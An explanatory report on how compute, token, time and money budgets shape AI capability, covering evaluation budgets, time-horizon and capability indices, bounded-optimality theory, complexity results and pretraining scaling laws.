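# Resources and AI capability: how far compute and other budgets limit what an AI system can do

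## What the claim says and how resources are measured

Building an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes computation, data, money and labour, and running it on each task takes computation, time and money. People who forecast AI progress from the growth of computing power need to know how closely a system's abilities depend on the amounts of these resources, and so do people who hope to keep AI under control by limiting what it can use. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which read and write text in small units called tokens (often short words or parts of longer ones), and agents, which are language models that work step by step with tools such as a command line.

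*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered 512 questions with a limit of 256 tokens per answer, then answered them again with a limit of 1,024 and no training in between. The higher limit improved 197 answers and made none worse, because the lower limit had cut answers off before the model finished them. In a separate test of 1,319 questions, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved no answers and made one worse. The model used only 2.9 more tokens on average.

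Budgets are larger for agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how long a hacking task could be, in human expert time, before a model's success rate fell below 80%. For one recent model, AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. A capability is therefore always a capability at some budget, and a test score is incomplete without the budget used. *LLM Complexity* (2026) includes the budget in its notation. Acc(c, n, b) is the share of correct answers on problem type c, at problem size n, under token budget b. To measure it, the experimenters let a model reason for up to 16,000 tokens, cut the same reasoning short at smaller budgets, and ask for an answer at each cut. Differences between budgets then reflect the extra reasoning rather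 than chance differences between separate attempts.

### Which resources, and spent on what

The phrase "resources allocated to a system's goals" can mean three things. It can mean the resources the developer used to build the system, including training compute (computation) for the main run, data, and research compute for experiments to find better methods. It can mean the resources the finished system may use on one task, chiefly inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works. Or it can mean how a system with several aims divides its total resources among them.

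These budgets can differ widely. A model that cost a hundred million dollars to train may run on a few cents of compute per question. An agent with 10 million tokens to repair ten software faults can use a million on each, or use nine million on the hardest and leave little for the rest. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) treats this last kind of choice as central to what an agent does. He describes an agent as continually deciding how much computation, information, money, risk and human attention to spend on deciding what to do next, and argues that a more valuable goal may reasonably receive more. Increasing an agent's total budget therefore need not increase the amount it spends on a particular goal.

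Besides compute, an AI system can run out of time or money. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which tests whether agents can rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, allows 10 billion tokens and 7 days per attempt on its regular leaderboard. A single run of one of its largest tasks cost $2,600. Data, tools, human help and feedback matter too. An agent that learns whether its answer was right can keep searching, while one without that feedback may stop at its first plausible guess. Permissions work differently from these resources, because even ten times the tokens will not help an agent whose task depends on a file it cannot open. Foster also separates capability from authority, since an agent may be able to delete a database without being authorised to do so.

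The scarcest resource tends to limit what an AI system can do, and testers can mistake one shortage for another. If an agent may take only 50 steps, doubling its token budget may change nothing. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a score that stops rising may reflect a cap on steps or a timeout, and that a failure may mean only that the budget ran out. They convert such caps into tokens to compare them. On one software benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, the usual limit of 250 steps came to roughly 16 million tokens.

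### Three claims that need separate tests

People who say that capability depends on resources may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest is that more resources never hurt if the system uses them well. This is close to a truism, because a system with 10 million tokens can do whatever it would have done with one million and leave the rest alone. A model that talks itself out of a right answer on a longer run does not refute it; that model used its budget badly. A real counterexample would be a case where even the best use of the larger budget came out behind, perhaps because the system could not decline the surplus, or because rivals reacted to it. The practical question, whether actual systems do better with more, is much more open, and some common ways of scoring cannot settle it. McFadyen and colleagues' main curves credit a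 run from the moment it first submits a right answer, whatever it submits afterwards, so those curves cannot fall. (A side analysis scores the last answer instead.)

A second claim is that resources set a ceiling, meaning that some level of performance is out of reach at a given budget. A single system that reaches that level within the budget would refute the claim. The ceiling can apply to one model, to all known methods, or to any possible method. The last version is the closest to bounded optimality, the theory of the best program a given machine can run. A new method that does the same work with a tenth of the compute would refute a ceiling on known methods, but not one on all possible methods.

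Failures are weak evidence for any of these ceilings. AISI points out that if a model's score is still climbing when the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Even a real limit does not have to come from the budget. AISI expects that past some point, extra budget only prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or met a problem it cannot solve with any amount of compute.

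The third claim is that resources predict capability, so that someone who knows how much compute went into a system can estimate its score within a stated error. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview by a research group that tracks the field, holds that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. That gives the direction of the effect, but a forecast also needs its size. Pairs of systems with equal compute and very different scores would count against the claim, as would a run of forecasts that missed by more than their stated error. The claim can fail even if resources set a ceiling on capability. The size of a car's fuel tank limits how far the car can go, but it is a poor guide to how far anyone will drive. The claim can also hold for the wrong reason. If the developers with the most computers also employ the best researchers, compute will predict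 capability even where much of that capability is due to the researchers.

### The measures

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. This report uses FLOP for the total number of operations, not for the rate that chip makers quote, which is FLOP per second. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token of training text, and running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and about 2 × 10¹² FLOP to process a thousand tokens. The rule leaves out some of the extra computation that very long texts require.

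Testers usually budget in tokens because outsiders rarely know a commercial model's parameter count. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) counts all the tokens the model reads and writes across its calls. An agent typically rereads its own history at each step, so input soon makes up most of the total. For example, three calls that read 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and write 1,000 each use 9,000 tokens, of which 6,000 are input. For the model in that study, an input token costs about 0.17 times as much as an output token, so these calls are equivalent to roughly 4,000 output tokens. A token budget also doesn't account for model size, although a token from a model a hundred times larger takes about a hundred times the computation.

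Budgets vary so widely that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a factor of 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Effective compute adjusts the amount of compute used for improvements in training methods. If a new method reaches the same score as an old one with a quarter of the compute, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method counts as 4 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP, measured against the old one. This factor of four, called algorithmic progress, depends on the old method chosen for comparison and the score both had to reach, so effective compute is an estimate rather than a count like FLOP.

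On the capability side, the most quoted measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed skilled people on tasks that ranged from picking out a script among four file names (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading simulator (8 hours). They then ran each model on the tasks about eight times and fitted a curve,

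p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and β the steepness of the drop. The horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, a model whose horizon is 2 hours succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its "80% horizon" is then 30 minutes.

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild, almost perfectly, a program that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task. Human times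 depend on who does the work, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same faults in METR's own code. And because each run has a token limit, a reported horizon should include that limit. AISI does this when it reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in its tests.

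The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models a score as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, and fits C, D and α together. With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. Epoch AI rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between models are meaningful. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures capability cleanly, and a specialised model can score low while excelling in its own field. Their list of models includes entries that combine a model with a reasoning budget, such as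 "Claude Opus 4 (16K thinking)".

How capability grows with compute depends on which of these scales is used. Under logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to the score, while under a power law it multiplies the score by a fixed factor. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in training compute added 10 ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 10 points would roughly quadruple it.

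| Training compute | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 140 | 1 hour |
| 100 | 150 | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 160 | 16 hours |

The ECI column grows logarithmically with compute, which looks like diminishing returns. The horizon column follows a power law (horizon proportional to compute to the power 0.6), so each tenfold increase in compute adds more hours than the last. Both columns describe the same imaginary models. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that when progress is plotted over time, ECI's straight line and the time horizon's steep curve are nearly the same graph with the vertical axis transformed, and that neither axis has a good claim to be the true one. Lewis adds that if hours of task length were capability itself, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would outweigh all earlier progress.

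Equal multiples on one scale can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. These objections mostly don't affect rankings of models or forecasts of a named measure, but they do undermine claims that capability itself is accelerating or levelling off, unless there is a reason to trust the scale.

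### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof can settle the first claim for an idealised agent. It can also establish an upper limit on what any possible method can achieve, which no experiment could do. However, the proof holds only under its own definitions, and it does not show how close a real model comes to the ideal.

In a controlled experiment, the tester changes one budget and holds the rest fixed, so they know what caused a difference in scores. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, keep the tools, prompts and token limits the same when comparing successive models. The results apply to the models, tasks and range of budgets tested, and extrapolating beyond that range is a forecast.

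Comparisons of existing models span far more compute than any one experimenter could afford, and they bear most directly on whether compute predicts capability. They are weak evidence about causes, because newer models tend to have more compute, better methods and better data at the same time.

A case report, such as the account of the program rebuilt for $251, shows that something is possible with the resources described. One sound report is enough to disprove a supposed limit on what those resources can achieve. It cannot give a success rate, since failed attempts often go unreported, and it seldom shows whether a smaller budget would have been enough.

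## What theory proves about agents with limited computation

In classical decision theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility (its average payoff, weighted by probability), and the theory assumes that finding this action takes no computation. No physical agent can meet this standard except on trivial problems. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), give the example of a chess program that searches every line of play to the end. It would choose the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

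The economist Herbert Simon proposed studying bounded rationality, the behaviour of agents with limited time and limited powers of deliberation. He mostly analysed satisficing, in which an agent accepts the first option that meets a quality threshold it has set. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a stricter standard, "type II" rationality, which requires an agent to maximise expected utility after accounting for the resources used in deliberation. A chess player who follows Good's rule stops analysing once another minute on the clock is worth more than the likely improvement in the move.

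Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), worked through such a rule for a medical system that must decide whether to treat a patient in intensive care. Computing for longer makes the system's estimate of the patient's condition more precise, but the delay makes the answer less valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that after t minutes the answer is worth 1 − e^(−t), and that delay multiplies this by e^(−0.1t). The net value peaks at 0.72 after 2.4 minutes and falls to 0.37 by 10 minutes, although the estimate is by then almost perfect. If the patient gets worse and the delay factor becomes e^(−t), the best time to stop is after 0.7 minutes. Urgency can also change which method is best. Horvitz compares a sampling method that starts slowly but ends up more precise with a cruder method that drops parts of the problem, and the cruder one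 is better in an emergency.

Rules like these don't account for the computation needed to apply them. Choosing the best course of deliberation is often harder than solving the original problem, and deciding how long to spend on that choice takes further computation. Horvitz concedes that a designer has to stop this regress somewhere.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising the program instead of each decision. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected value of what happens when program l runs on machine M in environments drawn from a set E. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V. V already accounts for time spent thinking, because a program that thinks for too long acts too late and has a lower V.

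For any computer with finite memory, there is always a program that performs at least as well as any other in a given set of environments. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds 2²⁶ bits, about 67 million, so it can store only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess. No method, known or unknown, can achieve better expected results on that machine in those environments. Russell and Subramanian managed to find such programs only for very simple machines.

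The worked example is a mail sorter. The machine scans the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin, or reject it, before the next one arrives. It has several recognition procedures, each with a running time t and a quality q (the chance of reading the address correctly). It runs some of them in a fixed order and, when time is up, acts on the best answer it has. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the most accurate procedure that can finish in time. If utility instead falls by a fixed amount c per second, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest q − ct.

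When the deadline is uncertain, running faster, less accurate procedures can give better results on average. Suppose three procedures with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 need 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The most accurate procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so running it alone gives an expected quality of 0.21. Running the quickest and then the middle one yields answers at 2 and 7 seconds, for an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is the highest these three can achieve, though the middle one alone does equally well. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% at the most productive letter rate, with no extra computation.

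Exact optimality is fragile, since one wasted instruction can be enough to lose it. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define asymptotic bounded optimality, which borrows from complexity theory the habit of ignoring constant factors. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every environment complexity n above n₀,

V(l, kM, n) ≥ V(l′, M, n).

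Here kM is the same machine made k times faster (or given k times the memory), and V(l, M, n) is the lowest value that program l obtains on M in any environment of complexity n. A program therefore only has to match the best one when its own machine is faster by a constant factor.

The looser standard makes general results possible. Russell and Subramanian build one program that works for any deadline, even one not known in advance. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and keeps the best answer so far. Compare it with a program that acts at time t. The first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and running every program up to that point takes less than 4t in total. A machine four times as fast finishes all of them by time t, so not knowing the deadline increases the compute needed by at most a factor of four.

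### Definitions of intelligence with and without a budget

Some well-known definitions of intelligence leave the machine out altogether. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

summed over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, so simple environments count for most. Two agents that behave identically get the same score even if one needs a pocket calculator and the other a data centre. Legg and Hutter thought efficiency important, but treated it as a separate property. The agent with the highest possible score is Hutter's AIXI, which weighs every program that could have produced its observations and picks the action with the best expected reward. No computer of any size can run it.

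Hutter also described AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Before it starts, it searches for proofs that these programs don't overstate the reward they will earn. At each step, it runs all the programs that passed and follows the one that guarantees the highest reward. AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof, but each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. For l = 100, about a dozen characters of text, that is roughly 10³⁰ times the limit for a single program. Russell and Subramanian remark that they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program unless k were enormous, and the factor 2^l in AIXItl is much like their k.

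Levin search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973, has a similar overhead. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. If some program of l bits finds and checks a solution in t steps, Levin search needs about 2^l × t steps. The base-2 logarithm of this number is l + log₂ t, so each extra bit of program to discover increases the search time as much as doubling t does. Knowing one bit of the program in advance therefore saves as much computation as halving t.

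In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as efficiency, meaning optimization power divided by the resources used. Optimization power depends on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved. If that share is 1/1,024, the agent has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimization power. How the number of bits grows with the resources used determines whether the ratio describes the system or mostly its budget.

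### Why blind search has logarithmic returns

Suppose a searcher draws outcomes at random and one outcome in 1,024 is good enough. Each try succeeds with probability p = 1/1,024, so the first success takes 1/p = 1,024 tries on average. The chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 63% at N = 1,024, so the search can take longer. The best of N random draws lies on average in the top 1/(N + 1) of all outcomes. If reaching the top 1/2^k counts as k bits, N tries give about log₂ N bits. Each doubling of the tries adds one bit, so twenty bits take about a million tries, a thousand times as many as ten bits.

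Yudkowsky's quotient is a fair way to compare two systems only when they have the same budget. A blind searcher scores about 0.01 bits per try with a budget of 1,024 tries and 0.00002 with a budget of a million, although its method hasn't changed.

Whether logarithmic growth in bits means diminishing returns also depends on how the value of outcomes is distributed. If value follows a bell curve, 10 bits corresponds to 3.1 standard deviations above the average and 20 bits to only 4.8. But if the share of outcomes worth more than x is 1/x, the best of N draws is typically worth about N, so doubling the number of draws roughly doubles the value of the best one.

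Structure in a problem can reduce the number of tries much more. A lock with ten on-off switches has 1,024 settings. If it gives no sign until it opens, each failed try rules out only one setting, so a searcher who never repeats a setting needs about 512 tries on average. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, ten tries are enough. With twenty switches, the search takes about half a million tries on average without clicks and at most twenty with them. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so no method can always identify one setting in 1,024 with fewer than ten such answers.

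Learning helps by improving the guesses before the search begins. A system that has learned to guess the right answer with probability 1/4 needs 4 tries on average instead of 1,024. This saves 8 bits, a factor of 256 in inference compute, but uses compute earlier, in training. Such savings depend on regularities in the problems. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method does better than guessing without repeats when results are averaged over every possible problem.

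Extra resources stop helping with easy goals for another reason. If one outcome in eight is good enough, the searcher succeeds within 8 tries 66% of the time, within 32 tries 98.6% of the time and within 64 tries 99.98% of the time. Doubling the budget beyond that barely raises the chance of success. The same is true of Simon's satisficing agent whenever its standard is modest, although an agent that wants ever greater certainty of success could still use more resources. A test of easy tasks will likewise show no benefit from a larger budget, whatever the system could do on harder ones.

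### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to n variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ checks. A computer that makes 10¹² checks a second can try every assignment of 56 variables in a day, and a thousand times as much compute adds 10 variables. The best algorithms from before 2026 take about 1.31ⁿ steps, which raises the one-day limit to roughly 145 variables, ignoring overheads. Even with these algorithms, each doubling of compute adds fewer than three variables.

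For some problems, slowness of this kind is provably unavoidable. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, implies for example that some problems are solvable in n³ steps but not in n². The proof constructs a problem that no fast program can solve. The input is the text of a program, and the task is to run that program on its own text for a limited number of steps and output the opposite of its answer. A program that solved this problem within the limit would have to contradict its own answer when given its own text, which is impossible. More time therefore makes more problems solvable, however much time is already available. The problems in the proof are artificial, but a few natural problems also have proven limits. For example, working out who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to an n × n board, takes exponential time.

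Most problems of practical interest have no such proof, so researchers rely on hardness assumptions. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. Checking every triple takes about n³/6 steps. Sorting the numbers first reduces this to about n², and for decades nobody improved on the exponent 2. Another concerned all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, where nobody had improved on the exponent 3. Researchers assumed that neither exponent could be lowered. They then used reductions, which translate one problem into another, to argue that the exponents for many other problems could not be lowered either. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch, includes notes he wrote two years earlier on why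 people believed these assumptions. His first reason was that many people had tried to find faster methods and failed, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both assumptions in October 2026 with algorithms that take on the order of n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. It had been asked to check and improve some cryptographic constructions.

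The algorithm computes selected entries in the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. Known reductions turn both 3SUM and APSP into this task. Suppose N²/√D of the N² entries are wanted. Computing them one at a time takes about N²√D operations, and computing the whole product with a fast method takes slightly more than N². The new algorithm starts from a fast method published in 1982, which repeatedly splits the product into smaller products, and skips those that aren't needed for any wanted entry. Many wanted entries share the same smaller products, so the algorithm takes only about N²/D^0.063 operations, fewer than the number of entries in the full product. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) reduces the technique to one rule,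 in which each entry is the sum of six products from a shared pool minus one product of its own.

The main ingredients had been in print since the early 1980s. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different 3SUM algorithm that fits in about five pages and needs no matrix multiplication. Experts had failed for decades to lower the exponent, but this was evidently weak evidence that it could not be lowered.

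Earlier proofs about 3SUM still hold. They show that programs need n² steps if they get information about the numbers only by comparing simple combinations of three of them. The new algorithms do other things with the numbers, so those proofs don't apply to them. But there is no longer the same reason to think some related problems are hard. For example, nobody has a much faster way to tell whether three of n points lie on a line, but the argument that none exists assumed that 3SUM was hard.

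Refutations of other assumptions soon followed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed several problems that their method did not cover, including satisfiability and versions of 3SUM with four or more numbers. By the end of October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and a separate paper from OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. In November, Chan and colleagues refuted the corresponding assumption for sums of any odd number of terms.

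Theorists are now falling back on weaker assumptions. Gasarch suggests conjecturing that 3SUM cannot be solved faster than n^1.5, at least until an AI finds a slightly faster algorithm. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue for an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above zero, which would still rule out anything close to a fast solution. The hypothesis may well hold, but a limit that rests on such an assumption is a limit on known methods, and anyone who bases a forecast on it should expect that it may change.

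### Can more resources hurt?

The weakest claim about resources is that a larger budget never hurts a system that uses it well. This assumes free disposal, the economists' term for being able to leave a surplus unused without penalty. Let W(b) be the highest expected value that any program can achieve with budget b. Every program that fits within b also fits within a larger budget b′ and can behave the same way there, so W(b′) ≥ W(b).

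Russell and Subramanian prove that, for the mail sorter with an uncertain deadline, adding a procedure to the end of a sequence never lowers the sequence's value if the new procedure's quality q′ is at least as high as the best quality so far, q. The gain is q′ − q times the probability that the new procedure finishes in time. This requires the sorter to know which of its answers is best. If it misjudges the quality of its procedures by up to 0.05, Russell and Subramanian's bound allows a loss of up to 0.1 compared with the best sequence.

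In the case of Horvitz's patient, computing past the peak lowers the net value, but an ideal agent would stop at the peak, so the case is not a counterexample.

Real systems most often break the premise that the agent picks the best program for its budget. A language model runs the program that training gave it. With a larger budget, it may never reach the answer it would have given with a smaller one, or it may replace that answer with a worse one, so longer reasoning sometimes lowers its score. Developers can partly restore the premise, for instance by stopping the model at a length that worked well before, but they may not know what length works well for a new kind of task.

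Another premise, that the surplus changes nothing else in the world, can fail when an agent has rivals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If unbounded players know that they will play a fixed number of rounds, they defect in all of them. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with limited memory. If each has fewer internal states than an exponential function of the number of rounds, a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists. In the simplest case, the machines have too few states to count to the last round. Both players can therefore end up worse off when both get more memory. Either could ignore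 the extra memory, but the other cannot be sure of that.

### Constants and typical cases

Theorems about growth rates leave out constant factors, which can matter more than the growth rate at realistic sizes. The new 3SUM exponent reduces the work by a factor of n^0.0008, which saves 1.6% for a billion numbers and halves the work only at about 2^1250 numbers. These figures ignore the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous, though they expect the exponents to improve.

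The 3-SAT results are even further from practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the paper's own settings that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of the Anthropic type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, however well their designers tune them. These results overturned a famous limit without making any 3-SAT problem that fits in a computer easier. Conversely, a method that performed every computation with a thousandth of the resources would not change any exponent, but it would greatly expand what a developer could do with a fixed budget.

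Most of these theorems also concern the worst case, the hardest input of each size. Programs for satisfiability routinely solve industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, because these problems have structure that the hardest ones lack. A cryptographic code, however, is useful only if typical instances are hard to break. The session that overturned the 3SUM assumption began with a question about the hardness of typical inputs, and Claude found an algorithm for those before extending it to all inputs.

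Russell and Subramanian define an average-case form of asymptotic bounded optimality, but it requires a probability for each environment the agent might face. Although an engineer can measure how often letters reach a sorting machine, nobody can write down the distribution of tasks that people will give a language model. Researchers therefore have to measure by experiment how fast the model's success rises with its budget.

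## Experiments that vary training compute

In a scaling experiment, researchers train many models with the same recipe (architecture, data source and training method) and vary only the size of the models and the amount of data. They fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the result of a larger run. If they have the resources for that run, they do it and check how far off the prediction was. Because the recipe is fixed, the results show the causal effect of model size and amount of data, but only for that recipe.

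Researchers use most of these experiments to predict loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.69 means about 18%.

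### Kaplan and Chinchilla

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would have taken about a million times the compute. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and train them on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years developers built very large models, such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

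Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one design, they fixed the compute and varied how it was split between parameters and tokens. They calculated training compute in FLOP as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With 10²¹ FLOP, a developer can train a model with 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, or one with 10 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. They found this lowest point for nine compute budgets and concluded that size and data should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per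 parameter.

DeepMind then tested the prediction with the compute it had used for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. This was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. The new model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, which was more than 7 percentage points above Gopher's score.

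Both teams had run careful experiments and fitted smooth curves, but their advice differed. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally shrinks those steps towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all models, so measurements taken early in a run made short training look worse than it was. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the disagreement in 2024 and found other causes, including how Kaplan's team counted the compute in the model's last layer and how long they took to raise the learning rate at the start. They also found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential. A scaling law can therefore fit well over many orders of magnitude and still lead to bad choices, because of details that the experiments didn't vary.

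### What lower loss costs

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to all their runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the reducible loss, one part due to the model's limited size and the other to its limited data. For Gopher the formula gives a loss of 1.99, and 0.25 of the 0.30 that is reducible comes from the data term. For Chinchilla it gives 1.94.

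The exponents determine how much compute an improvement takes. Halving the size term takes 2^(1/0.34) = 7.7 times the parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28) = 11.9 times the tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. A developer who already splits compute optimally between the two cannot do it with less. The reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.154. Ten times the compute removes 30% of it, and removing three quarters takes more than 8,000 times the compute. With 90 times the compute, Chinchilla's total loss would fall only from 1.94 to 1.81, which would raise the average probability of the right token from 14% to 16%.

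The figure of 90 is less certain than it looks. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which reduce the 90-fold increase to about 49-fold. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Its error margins were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The new fit agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the published formula implied about 70. A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), based on Hoffmann's runs with another dataset, gives 0.353 for both exponents, or about 51-fold. The lower figures don't mean that all progress takes less compute, because Besiroglu and colleagues put E at 1.82, which leaves Chinchilla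 with a reducible loss of only 0.16 to halve.

The formula also fits existing runs better than it predicts larger ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted it to the runs in Hoffmann's data that used less compute, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much. The predictions were clearly less accurate than the fit to the full data, and they got worse as the difference in compute grew. Li and Maddison's own formula treats training as a noisy descent on a simple curved surface and also accounts for batch size (how much text the model processes between updates). Its predictions were more accurate at up to 1,000 times the compute used for fitting, but their largest runs used about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

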